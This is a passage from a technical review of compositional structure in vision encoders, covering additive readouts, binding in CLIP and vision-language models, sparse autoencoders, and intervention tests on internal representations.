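*When Does Disentanglement Enable Compositional Generalization?* disputes the emphasis on coverage for sequence models. It attributes their failures to hidden states that do not separate which elements are present from how they are related. The two explanations are compatible, since wider coverage produced the better-organised representations in the vision experiments.

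### What additive readouts cannot learn

Even an ideal representation of the parts doesn't guarantee correct answers about the whole. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, start with representations in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, and examine what a trained readout can do with new combinations. Their models can memorise any training set because they can pass the representation through a fixed non-linear network before the readout. But for a new pair of components, the output is always a sum, f₁(first) + f₂(second). With three or more components, the sum can also include terms for smaller combinations that occurred in training.

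A readout that adds a separate score for each item can recognise colour and shape, but it can't detect whether two items belong to the same group. If X and Y come from different groups, the readout should give a positive score to (X, X) and (Y, Y), and a negative score to (X, Y) and (Y, X). Let f₁ and f₂ be the scores for the first and second items in a pair. The scores of the first two pairs then add up to f₁(X) + f₁(Y) + f₂(X) + f₂(Y), and so do the scores of the last two. The same total can't be both positive and negative. A model of this kind can't learn that A matches B and B matches C, and infer that A matches C. But it can learn an order by giving each item a rank and subtracting one rank from the other.

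Tasks that a sum can solve may still go wrong. In one example, the model had to add two hidden numbers between −4 and 4 after training on every pair that contained a zero. Part of its representation was specific to each pair, and the readout used that part to memorise some of the training answers. Lippl and Stachenfeld derive the resulting error exactly. Predictions for new pairs are too small by the factor

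m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the share of the representation devoted to each single component and p is the number of values that appear in training with every partner. Here p is 1, and S was 0.4, so m is ⅔. The model predicts 4 for 3 + 3. If nothing in the representation is specific to pairs, S is ½ and m is 1, so the predictions are exact. Convolutional networks trained on pairs of digits, and larger networks trained on pairs of photographs, showed the same shrinkage.

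Another failure came from misleading training data. In one task, a context signal determined which of two features mattered. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, and the deep networks learned to rely on it. They did worse than chance on the combinations left out of training, but better than chance when fewer were left out.

The converse of Proposition 1 avoids these failures because it assumes exact additivity, suitable training sets and a task of naming base concepts. For the different task of generating images, *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* found that a model given disentangled inputs could still fail on new combinations because it blended memorised training examples. The model composed well only when its architecture or training data forced it to turn each factor into pixels separately.

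## Scenes with several objects, and meanings that depend on context

Most of the tests so far describe one object at a time. A picture with two objects adds the problem of binding: its vector has to record which colour belongs to which shape, as well as which colours and shapes are present. Plain addition can't do this, because the order of the terms doesn't matter:

red + cube + blue + sphere = blue + cube + red + sphere.

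If an encoder built its vectors this way, a red cube beside a blue sphere would have the same vector as a blue cube beside a red sphere, so no readout, however complex, could distinguish the two scenes.

This shows that a plain sum of base concepts cannot fully describe a scene. Additivity may still hold within one object, with "red cube" exactly equal to red + cube. A scene may also be a sum of other parts. If the attributes are "colour of the cube" and "colour of the sphere", for example, the two scenes have different values, and their vectors can pass the equal-shift test.

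Additivity within objects does conflict with binding if the encoder simply adds up the vectors of the objects in a scene. The difference between the two scenes is then

u(red cube) + u(blue sphere) − u(blue cube) − u(red sphere),

which is zero exactly when the four single objects pass the equal-shift test. The four vectors used earlier, (2, 1) for the red cube, (2, 3) for the red sphere, (0, 1) for the blue cube and (0, 5) for the blue sphere, fail that test. The scenes therefore get different sums, (2, 6) and (2, 4). In an encoder of this kind, the residuals that lower R² for single objects are the only part of the vector that carries binding. Real encoders can combine objects in other ways, but a perfect additive score on single objects isn't obviously what one should want from them.

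### Two codes that preserve binding

One remedy is to multiply the left object's vector by a matrix A and the right object's by a matrix B before adding them, as Andreas did for messages. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for cube and −1 for sphere. Without the matrices, a red cube (1, 1) and a blue sphere (−1, −1) add up to (0, 0), as do a blue cube (−1, 1) and a red sphere (1, −1). If A changes nothing and B doubles every coordinate, a red cube to the left of a blue sphere becomes (1, 1) + (−2, −2) = (−1, −1), and a blue cube to the left of a red sphere becomes (−1, 1) + (2, −2) = (1, −1).

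The scenes now differ, but a linear readout still can't recover the colour of the left object. The first coordinate is 3 or −1 when that object is red and 1 or −3 when it is blue, so no threshold separates the colours. The code needs more coordinates. If A copies the left object into coordinates one and two, and B copies the right object into coordinates three and four, the scenes become (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1), and each property of each object has its own coordinate. The number of coordinates then grows with the number of positions, and the codes for a red cube on the left and a red cube on the right share no coordinates.

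Smolensky's tensor products instead multiply each attribute vector by a vector for the object it belongs to. The product of two vectors is a table that contains every coordinate of one times every coordinate of the other. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let the vectors for the objects be (1, 0) for the cube and (0, 1) for the sphere. The two scenes are:

| Scene | Bound pairs | First row | Second row |
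|---|---|---|---|
| red cube, blue sphere | red ⊗ cube + blue ⊗ sphere | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| blue cube, red sphere | blue ⊗ cube + red ⊗ sphere | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Multiplying the table by the cube's vector gives the cube's colour, which is (1, 0) in the first scene and (0, 1) in the second. If the sphere's vector were (0.6, 0.8), the same multiplication in the first scene would give red + 0.6 × blue, because the object vectors overlap. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead would remove the blue, because that vector is orthogonal to the sphere's. A vector that isolates one object's colour in this way exists whenever the object vectors are linearly independent.

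A tensor-product code is still a sum, but each term is a pair, such as a colour bound to a shape. Eight colours and eight shapes make 64 pairs from 16 base concepts. The code builds each pair by multiplying the vectors for its colour and shape, so it doesn't need a lookup table.

Attribute vectors with d coordinates and object vectors with m coordinates need a table of d × m numbers, or 262,144 if both have 512. Circular convolution adds up the table along its diagonals to give a vector of the original length, but recovery is then only approximate.

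### CLIP on one object and on two

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, tested CLIP on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. In the single-object dataset, the task was to pick the right label ("red cube") from five. The two-object dataset used the same labels, but two of the four wrong ones paired one object's colour with the other's shape, such as "red sphere" and "yellow cube" for a red cube beside a yellow sphere. In the relational dataset, the labels were phrases such as "cube behind sphere". None of the test labels appeared in training.

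The researchers compared CLIP with a fine-tuned version and with a version that learned new input vectors for the words. They also built labels with five explicit composition functions. Three were addition, coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication and circular convolution. The fourth, a "type-logical" model, multiplied a noun's vector by a matrix for the adjective. The fifth, a "role-filler" model following Smolensky, used convolution to bind each word to its grammatical role and then added the results.

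| Source of the label vectors | Single object | Two objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 92.4% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 78.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, new word inputs | 88.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Addition | 85.2% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Multiplication | 5.4% | 0.1% | 25.8% |
| Circular convolution | 4.1% | 0.3% | 25.0% |
| Type-logical | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Role-filler | 80.6% | 20.4% | 22.8% |

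CLIP scored 31.4% on two objects, while random guessing would score 20%. CLIP's score is close to the 33% expected from using only a list of the concepts present, which rules out most of the unrelated labels and leaves three to guess from. CLIP's mistakes fit this explanation, since 98% of them had exactly one word wrong.

Scores near zero need another explanation, because even guessing does better. The fine-tuned CLIP was right 87% of the time on pairs from its training set. Many of the mixed-up labels were pairs it had been trained on, so it probably preferred them because they were familiar. The relational test had only two correct labels ("cylinder in front of cube" and its equivalent, "cube behind cylinder"), so a model that always preferred other phrases would score zero.

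The role-filler model's failure is not evidence against using tensor products to represent scenes. Lewis and colleagues used the model only to build the label vectors. The scene's vector came from CLIP's image encoder, which they left unchanged. If that vector doesn't encode which colour belongs to the cube, no way of composing the label can help.

### Missing from the vector, or lost in matching

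Low accuracy at matching labels doesn't prove that the image vector lacks the information. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested caption matching and the content of the image vector separately. They first had CLIP choose between a correct caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and the same caption with the colours swapped. It was right 56% of the time on pictures of simple shapes, and 51% and 50% of the time on two sets of animal pictures. They then trained linear readouts to name the colour of a given object from the image vector, without using the text. On new combinations of two objects, the readouts were right 96%, 99% and 95% of the time on the three sets.

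Koishigarina and colleagues compare the 96% accuracy with 12%, the chance of correctly guessing one of eight colours. A stricter baseline assumes that the vector records which colours are present but not which object has each one. A readout that guessed between the two colours would then be right about 56% of the time, slightly more than half because the two objects have the same colour in an eighth of the combinations. The 96% is still far higher, so CLIP's image vectors contain binding information. Accuracy fell to around 60% as the number of objects rose to ten.

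Another of their experiments provides weaker evidence. They trained linear readouts to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects. But without the red sphere, a picture has equal numbers of spheres and green objects, and with it, there is one more sphere than green objects. A vector that accurately encoded how many objects had each colour and how many had each shape would therefore be enough, even if it didn't encode which colour went with which shape. Such precise counts seem unlikely for a crowded picture, but the test doesn't rule them out.

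If the information is in both the image and the text vectors, a small correction might be enough to match them. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the text vectors by a single matrix, which they trained with colour-swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose to between 94% and 97%. But a matrix of this kind, trained on everyday photographs, lowered a smaller CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%.

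In these experiments, the pairs of objects were new but every colour had appeared with every shape. On Lewis and colleagues' two-object dataset, where some colour-shape pairs never appear in training, the corrected CLIP scored 1.3%. It scored 94.3% when Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled the data so that every pair appeared in training. Perhaps each pair has its own direction in the image vectors, and a readout has to learn each one separately. A preference for familiar labels could also explain the low score.

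More crowded scenes give a clearer picture of the form that binding takes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding information as the number of bits by which a vector reduces uncertainty about which objects are present. Their pictures each contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes, an uncertainty of 39.9 bits. They tried to recover these bits from DINOv2's summary vector, which represents the whole image:

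| Readout | Share of all binding information | Share beyond knowing which colours and shapes are present |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic (uses products of pairs of coordinates) | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |

Linear readouts recovered almost nothing about which colours and shapes went together. Quadratic readouts did nearly as well as the deep network, even when Huang and colleagues made all the readouts for red objects share one part and all those for squares share another. By their figures, these constrained readouts still recovered about 39% of the binding information. Much of the binding in DINOv2's vector therefore follows a common rule for colours and shapes, but the rule involves multiplication. The vector may contain a rough map of where each colour is and another of where each shape is, in which case the product would measure how much the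 maps overlap.

The encoder also produces a separate vector for each small patch of the image, and Huang and colleagues recovered 92.2% from the full set. Most of the loss therefore occurs when a whole scene has to fit into one vector. They note that such readouts measure what can be decoded, which may be more than the model uses.

### How well current models bind

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, usually give a language model the patch vectors rather than one summary vector, so they may not share CLIP's failures. Still, the leading models in 2024 had trouble with scenes containing several objects. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two others to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew.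 When the target had a unique colour, the models were always right, however many objects there were.

Some small models now do well on simple cases. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 100% on three synthetic tests of the relative positions of objects, and 88% on a harder benchmark, What'sUp. The larger Pixtral-12B scored between 55% and 63% on the synthetic tests and 44% on What'sUp.

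Photographs of similar objects still cause errors. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a binding error as an answer that is wrong for the object in question but right for another object of the same kind, such as the colour of the next car. Its pictures contain groups of three to six objects. Gemini-3.5-Flash answered 80.1% of the questions correctly and made binding errors on 5.8%, while Qwen3-VL-Plus answered 81.5% correctly and made binding errors on 9.3%. The five open models made binding errors on 19.8% of questions on average. Most of Gemini's errors were therefore not binding errors but other mistakes, such as naming a colour that no object in the group had.

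Xu and colleagues also report that about 80% of the binding errors came from a neighbouring object, and conclude that neighbours compete. But most of the groups have only three objects, and in those groups both of the other objects are neighbours of the middle one. If the wrong answers came from the other objects at random, roughly 60% would still come from neighbours. Errors therefore come from neighbours more often than chance would predict, but the effect is smaller than the 80% figure suggests.

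*What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on much denser scenes, and the best model was right about 52.8% of the time on real photographs. Each target had an average of 48 other objects of the same kind around it, so the questions needed long descriptions to identify it. Marking the target in the picture raised accuracy by about 15.5 points on average, so part of the difficulty was in finding the object, which comes before binding.

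These studies tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, and newer models may do better. On this evidence, binding is no longer a general weakness in scenes with a few distinct objects, but models still make binding errors when there are many similar ones.

### How vision-language models keep objects apart

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, showed one of these models, Qwen2-VL-7B, a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that named all but one, and studied how it described the remaining object. In the middle layers, the model's internal vector mainly encoded that object's position. In later layers, it encoded the object's colour and shape. The model apparently locates the object first and then retrieves its features.

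To test this, they changed the vectors that the model uses to find patches. They averaged the difference between two positions over many images, then added it to the patches of one object and subtracted it from those of the other. When asked for the colour of one object, the model then gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a readout, because it shows that the model uses the position information. The result also supports an additive structure, because adding and subtracting a vector swaps the position part whatever the object's colour and shape.

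The position signal was weaker when objects shared colours and shapes. In a 4-by-4 grid, accuracy was 79% when the objects had little in common and 59% when they had a lot in common. Replacing the weak signal with an average one from the easier pictures raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, so weak position signals explain about half of the gap.

Shared parts may be why similar objects interfere with one another. Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors imply compositional representations, since a model with a separate, unrelated vector for every composite would have no reason to combine a green X and a yellow triangle into a yellow X. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by comparing the model's vectors for single letters in four colours. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had intermediate similarity,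 as expected if each vector is a sum of parts. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with this pattern, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if every composite had its own unrelated vector. When the model searched a crowded picture, its attention went mainly to the wrong objects that shared a feature with the target.

People avoid this interference by attending to one object at a time, and models can learn to do something similar. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained the model to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. After training on pictures with up to ten objects, it could count 11 to 15. The accuracy of a version trained to answer directly fell to 0% on the larger counts. On photographs, both versions had trouble even with counts they had seen in training. On the synthetic tasks at least, handling objects in sequence let the model keep its shared parts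 and avoid binding errors.

### Adding whole objects to a scene

Some encoders reserve a separate block of coordinates, called a slot, for each object. Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, developed a test that also works for encoders without slots. It applies the equal-shift idea to whole objects. Image B is image A with some objects added, such as two blue cubes, and image D is image C with the same objects added in the same places. If objects add, then

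z(B) − z(A) + z(C) = z(D).

The COAT score is one minus the ratio of the distance between the two sides to the average distance when a random image replaces D. A score of 1 (published as 100%) is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. An encoder must first pass a test with deliberately wrong versions of D. One version lacks an object or has a different one, another has an object with one attribute changed, and a third is the result of adding and subtracting the images pixel by pixel. An encoder that ignores its input or ignores colour fails this test.

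Raw pixels scored 97% when the objects didn't overlap, because adding an object then changes only the pixels it covers. Xie and colleagues therefore chose 1,600 test cases in which objects hid parts of one another, which lowered the pixels' score to 75%. Two encoders without slots, both trained to reconstruct images, failed the preliminary test. A third, trained to recognise different views of the same image, passed only when the researchers compared the directions of the shifts and ignored their lengths. It then scored 14%, compared with 36% for pixels.

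Slots didn't guarantee success either. Slot Attention, an encoder that separates objects well enough to outline them, scored 49%. It often gave one object two slots, and its unused slots weren't empty. After the researchers corrected both problems using the part of the model that draws the image, its score rose to 77%, barely above the score for raw pixels.

A high COAT score would not establish binding, because none of the wrong images swaps attributes between two objects. An encoder that counts colours and shapes without linking them would satisfy the equation, since adding a blue cube always adds one "blue" and one "cube". Its counts would also change when one attribute of one object changes. A tensor-product code would satisfy the equation too.

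### When the meaning of a part depends on the whole

Context can also change what a word or attribute contributes to the whole. Depending on the case, this is a problem with the model, the definition of compositionality, or the list of concepts.

Tang, Yamada and colleagues found in *When are lemons purple?* (2023) that CLIP tends to label a lemon purple when there is an aubergine beside it. A small example shows how this can happen when a representation does not bind colours to objects. Let lemon and yellow both be (1, 0), because they nearly always occur together, and let aubergine and purple both be (0, 1). A picture of a lemon and an aubergine is then (1, 1). "Yellow lemon" is (2, 0) and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the picture, while "purple lemon" is (1, 1) and has a similarity of 1. "Purple lemon" scores higher because "purple" matches the aubergine, while "yellow" only repeats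 the information in "lemon".

CLIP failed partly because of the test itself. Koishigarina and colleagues argue that a label for one object only partly describes a picture with two, and that CLIP learned to find the text that best fits the whole image. Their own test uses swapped captions, which avoid this problem, and CLIP failed that test too.

An encoder that represented "hot dog" as the sum of "hot" and "dog" would get a perfect reconstruction score but misrepresent the food, because the list of concepts wrongly treats the phrase as a composite. Researchers can fix this by listing "hot dog" as one value of the attribute "object", so that "burnt hot dog" can be an ordinary composite. They need to make such changes before they see the scores, because if they could add a new base concept whenever a sum failed, no result could count against additivity. Photographs don't have the same ambiguity,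 since a panting dog and a sausage in a bun look nothing alike.

"Green house" is harder to classify. The phrase can also mean a glass building, and its green can differ from the green in "green apple", as in the images that Trager and colleagues generated. An encoder that records the actual shade should then fail the equal-shift test, because changing red to green changes a house and an apple differently. The failure counts against a definition that requires equal shifts, or against a list of concepts with only one value for green. Replacing "green" with several measured shades could restore additivity but would require more base concepts.

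A more flexible definition would let the adjective act on the noun, as in the type-logical model, where "green" is a matrix that can change each noun differently. But a matrix for vectors of 768 coordinates has 589,824 entries. In Lewis and colleagues' single-object dataset, green and brown each appeared with only one shape in training, so the training data gave little evidence of what their matrices should do to other shapes. Allowing for context in this way made it much harder to generalise. The type-logical model was almost perfect on the training labels but scored 0.9% on new ones, whereas simple addition scored 85.2%.

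Grouping is a limit of the definition. Stein and colleagues' example was the difference between a "small (blue car)" and a "(small blue) car", which an unordered sum can't express. Position-specific matrices can express it if they are applied at every level of the phrase. Suppose the first part of each group keeps its value and the second is doubled:

small (blue car) = small + 2 × (blue + 2 × car) = small + 2 × blue + 4 × car

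(small blue) car = (small + 2 × blue) + 2 × car = small + 2 × blue + 2 × car.

A photograph of a small blue car has no such brackets, so an image encoder that treats the two phrases alike may be correct. The word "small" is more of a problem in photographs, since a small elephant is larger than a large mouse. Datasets such as dSprites avoid this by defining size as a scale factor. With everyday labels, one vector for "small" would have to cover very different sizes, so a poor fit might be due to the label rather than the encoder.

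## From geometry to claims about how a model works

A low reconstruction error is evidence about where a model's vectors lie. People often want to conclude more from it, for instance that the model recognises a red sphere by detecting red and detecting a sphere. Four claims are easy to confuse here, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The embeddings have additive structure. | The sums beat shuffled labels and predict composites left out of the fit. |
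| A method has found the model's own concepts. | Other methods, training runs and datasets give the same vectors, and rival decompositions fit worse. |
| The model uses these concepts. | Replacing one concept inside the network changes the matching part of its behaviour and nothing else. |
| The computation has matching parts. | Removing the weights that handle one subtask damages that subtask and spares the others. |

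None of these claims follows from the one above it. Embeddings may be additive only because the images themselves are, and in Xie and colleagues' test even raw pixels were nearly additive. A network may have separate vectors for colour and shape that its later layers ignore, or it may use both vectors but process them with the same weights. Even the proof that stable generalisation requires additive embeddings supports only the first claim.

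### Rival decompositions of the same vectors

A concept is part of how a model works if the model's later layers respond to it as a separate unit. A set of vectors that reconstructs the embeddings may not represent such concepts, because many different sets can reconstruct the same embeddings equally well.

Suppose an encoder places all its images at seven points in the plane: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These points are the sums of two attributes with three values each:

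- first attribute: (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1)
- second attribute: (0, 0), (−1, 0) or (0, −1)

They are also the sums of three attributes with two values each:

- first attribute: (0.5, 0) or (−0.5, 0)
- second attribute: (0, 0.5) or (0, −0.5)
- third attribute: (0.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 0.5)

Both decompositions have an R² of 1. The two cases differ only in how often each point occurs. If all combinations are equally common, a third of the images lie at (0, 0) in the first case and a quarter in the second.

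Labels remove this ambiguity because they determine which images to average for "red". But then the researcher has supplied the concepts, so a good fit shows only that those concepts describe the embeddings well.

Methods that work without labels choose between decompositions by imposing a constraint, so their results satisfy it whatever the encoder is like. For example, Compositional Concept Extraction would find orthogonal attributes even in random vectors, and a method that allows only eight concepts per image will describe every image with at most eight. A more informative test is to measure how much accuracy drops under the constraint, and whether it drops more for an untrained encoder.

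### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for finding concepts without labels. It rebuilds each vector x inside a network as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each dictionary vector d, together with its weight z, is called a feature. A small network computes the weights from x, and none are negative and most are zero. Training adjusts the dictionary and the network together to reduce the squared reconstruction error. To keep the weights sparse, some versions allow only a fixed number of non-zero weights, while others add a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights.

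Suppose the embeddings of the nine composites in the grid are exact sums of three colour vectors and three shape vectors, all of length 1 and orthogonal to one another. Two quite different dictionaries rebuild them perfectly:

| Dictionary | Features | Active features per image | Sum of weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per base concept | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One feature per composite | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

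The second dictionary has a single feature for "red sphere" and none for "red". It is sparser by both measures, even though the embeddings are perfectly additive. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the same argument about red triangles and points out that the argument holds even when colour and shape are independent in the model.

The second dictionary is a lookup table, so it could rebuild nine unrelated vectors just as well. A low reconstruction error therefore can't show that the encoder builds "red sphere" from "red" and "sphere". Some SAEs have 32,000 features, which is enough to give each of the 4,352 pairs of 68 animals and 64 backgrounds in PUG-Animal its own feature.

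Leaving a combination out of the training images would distinguish the two dictionaries. If the images include no red cylinders, the dictionary of base concepts can still rebuild the embeddings of red cylinders exactly, but the dictionary of pairs has to use a feature such as "red cube", which leaves 75% of the squared length unexplained. Another option is to train a second SAE on the feature vectors of the first. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this often reveals more basic features inside the original ones.

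SAEs can also divide concepts too finely. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that SAEs trained on a language model split a two-valued attribute into ten or more features with no clear meaning. In a toy example, the data formed two round clouds, so the ideal dictionary had two features, but an SAE with many random features had a lower total loss than one with those two.

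### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under some conditions there is only one efficient dictionary. If a dictionary rebuilds every vector exactly, using at most K features for each, then no other exact dictionary can use fewer than K features per vector, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some vectors. They give the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree", which saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own.

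The theorem does not apply to the grid, so it does not rule out the dictionary of pairs, which uses one feature per image instead of two. The theorem requires every combination of K features to occur, at many different strengths. In the grid, no object is both red and green, and every red object is equally red. If redness and roundness varied independently in strength, one feature could no longer fit all the red spheres.

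Peng and colleagues also tested whether SAEs of different sizes find the same features, using two models that embed text. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Features that recur are unlikely to be accidents of one training run, although a common pair could recur too. The test would be equally useful for vision encoders.

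### Regions in place of directions

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,000 features on DINOv2, using 1.4 million images. DINOv2 represents each image as 261 vectors of 768 coordinates, most of them for small patches of the image. The SAE reconstructed each vector from eight features, with an R² above 88%. Ordinary SAEs find different features from one training run to the next, so Fel and colleagues required each feature vector to be an average of vectors DINOv2 had produced.

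This R² is much higher than the 0.4 to 0.6 that Uselis and colleagues found for additive decompositions. The two aren't comparable, though, because the SAE can choose any eight of its 32,000 features for each patch, and none of them has to be a base concept.

Some of the features are easy to misread. For several kinds of animal, one of the three most important features for classification was active everywhere except on the animal. It looked like a background detector, but its activation disappeared when the researchers removed the animal from the picture.

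The features were also less orthogonal than the random vectors training started from. Some formed tight clusters, and others pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. Opposite features are compatible with additivity. Centring makes the vectors for the two values of a two-valued attribute exact opposites, and an SAE without negative weights needs a feature for each. Fel and colleagues suggest that the SAE may place more features in directions where DINOv2's vectors vary most, which could explain the clusters. Requiring features to be averages of real vectors may also have contributed.

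They propose that concepts are regions, not directions. On this view, each attribute has several landmarks, such as "red" and "yellow" for colour. A patch's vector is the sum of one weighted average per active attribute:

x = Σᵢ (wᵢ₁aᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂aᵢ₂ + …), where the weights for each attribute i are non-negative and add up to 1.

The additive model is the special case in which one landmark per attribute has all the weight. The general version also allows mixtures such as orange, halfway between red and yellow, but nothing beyond the landmarks. Berasi and colleagues found that a pizza looked more burnt as they scaled up the vector for "burnt", which seems to favour directions over landmarks. This result could still fit the proposal if their average "burnt" vector lay well inside the region bounded by the landmarks.

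Fel and colleagues motivate the proposal with how transformers work. Each attention head, a component that gathers information from different patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. Transformers therefore naturally produce sums of averages, but they do so even before training. The vectors that a head averages also differ from image to image, so they aren't necessarily landmarks for shared concepts.

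The experiments are suggestive at best. Straight lines between patch vectors quickly left the region where real vectors lie, while paths through neighbouring vectors stayed close to it, as they were almost bound to because they were made of real vectors. Averages of just ten landmarks also rebuilt an image's vectors more accurately than the SAE did, but the landmarks were fitted to each image separately, while the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images. Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

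Fel and colleagues also prove that one generally can't recover the separate regions from their sum. For example, the outline of the seven points above is a hexagon, which is both the sum of two triangles and the sum of three line segments. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to work out which parts the network actually added.

### What a score for "red" measures

With CLIP, one can avoid the search for features by comparing an image with the prompt "this is red". The score then has a name, but it may depend on more than redness. Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022), in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, tested such scores with a method called CompMap:

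1. Score each image against a prompt for every base concept, such as "this is ripe" and "this is apple".
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the composite, such as "ripe apple", from these scores.
3. Train another linear classifier on human labels, which are 1 for base concepts that are present and 0 for the rest. It learns roughly the rule an expert would write, with high weights for "ripe" and "apple" and low weights for everything else.
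4. Give the human labels to both classifiers and compare their accuracy.

Usefulness is the first classifier's accuracy when it uses the model's own scores. The gap in step 4 measures interpretability, and a smaller gap is better. Suppose red-winged blackbirds usually appear against green backgrounds. A classifier that relies on the score for "green" may then be useful for photographs, but it will fail when the labels describe only the bird.

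Yun and colleagues tested CLIP and two other vision-language models, ViLT and ALBEF. The MIT-States figures below balance accuracy on seen and unseen pairs. The CUB figures are for identifying 200 bird species.

| Source of training scores | MIT-States, model's scores | MIT-States, human labels | CUB, model's scores | CUB, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20.4% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 8.0% |
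| ViLT | 15.1% | 16.3% | 40.1% | 9.2% |
| ALBEF | 18.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 7.6% |
| Human labels | n/a | 99.9% | n/a | 98.0% |

The classifier trained on CLIP's scores identified about half the birds when given those scores, but only 8% when given perfect descriptions. On MIT-States, its highest weights matched the correct object 68.5% of the time and the correct attribute 34.3% of the time. On CUB, it didn't match all the attributes correctly for any species.

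Yun and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn interpretable base concepts, but the gap could have other causes. The classifiers learned from graded scores but then received only zeros and ones. When scores are noisy and correlated, the best linear classifier may also use irrelevant concepts to cancel noise. A large gap shows that the classifier's rule differs from the expert's, but the score for "red" might still measure redness fairly well.

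A colour score can also reflect an object's usual colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained linear readouts for colour on five encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, and tested them on kinds of object the readouts had not been trained on. The readouts did worse on greyscale pictures, but they could still recover an object's usual colour from them, and from pictures that showed the object in a different colour. A vector for "yellow" averaged from ordinary photographs of bananas and lemons may therefore combine the colour in the picture with the object's usual colour.

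### Replacing one concept and leaving the rest

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers can change it partway through the computation. If z is an internal vector for a red sphere, they replace it with

z′ = z − u(red) + u(blue)

and let the later layers continue from there. The network should then respond as if the sphere were blue, without changing its answers about shape. Adding a random vector of the same length should not have this effect. Replacing everything except the colour component should leave the answers about colour unchanged.

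Such an edit can go wrong, as the four-vector example shows, where spheres have a second coordinate above 2. Replacing red with blue moves the red sphere from (2, 3) to (0, 4), which is still a sphere, but moves the red cube from (2, 1) to (0, 2), on the boundary between cubes and spheres. This happens because the average colour shift also raises the second coordinate, which separates the shapes.

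The choice of layer also matters. If z is the final embedding and a linear readout gives the answer, the edit changes the score by w · (u(blue) − u(red)), where w is the readout's weight vector. We can calculate this change without running the network, so the result gives no evidence about how the network processes colour.

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* applied the test inside vision transformers fine-tuned to decide whether two objects had the same colour and shape. With 16 colours and 16 shapes, the CLIP and DINOv2 versions were right more than 99% of the time. The researchers searched for one subspace that carried colour and another that carried shape. Then, for pictures of two objects that differed only in colour, they replaced the colour component of one object's vectors so that the colours matched. In the early layers of both models, this could change the answer from "different"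 to "same". From layer 5 of 12 onwards, edits to the objects' vectors worked no better than chance, perhaps because the information had moved to vectors for the background.

The comparison also worked with some artificial colours. When the researchers gave both objects the sum of two real colour components, the model often judged them the same. Averages of real components worked less well, and random vectors didn't work at all. The model therefore needed components that resembled real ones, but it hadn't simply memorised a list of colours.

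Another task in the same study shows that a network may not use information that a readout can recover. The model saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs were of the same kind, with matching objects in both or in neither. A linear readout could recover whether a pair matched from about layer 5 to the last layer. Adding the direction for "different" to the representation of a matching pair at layer 5 reliably changed the model's judgement, but the effect dropped sharply when the direction was added at later layers.

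The search for the colour and shape subspaces selects those in which replacements succeed. Critics have argued that such a search can be flexible enough to find subspaces that don't reflect how the network normally works. The researchers say a control experiment they ran supports their interpretation.

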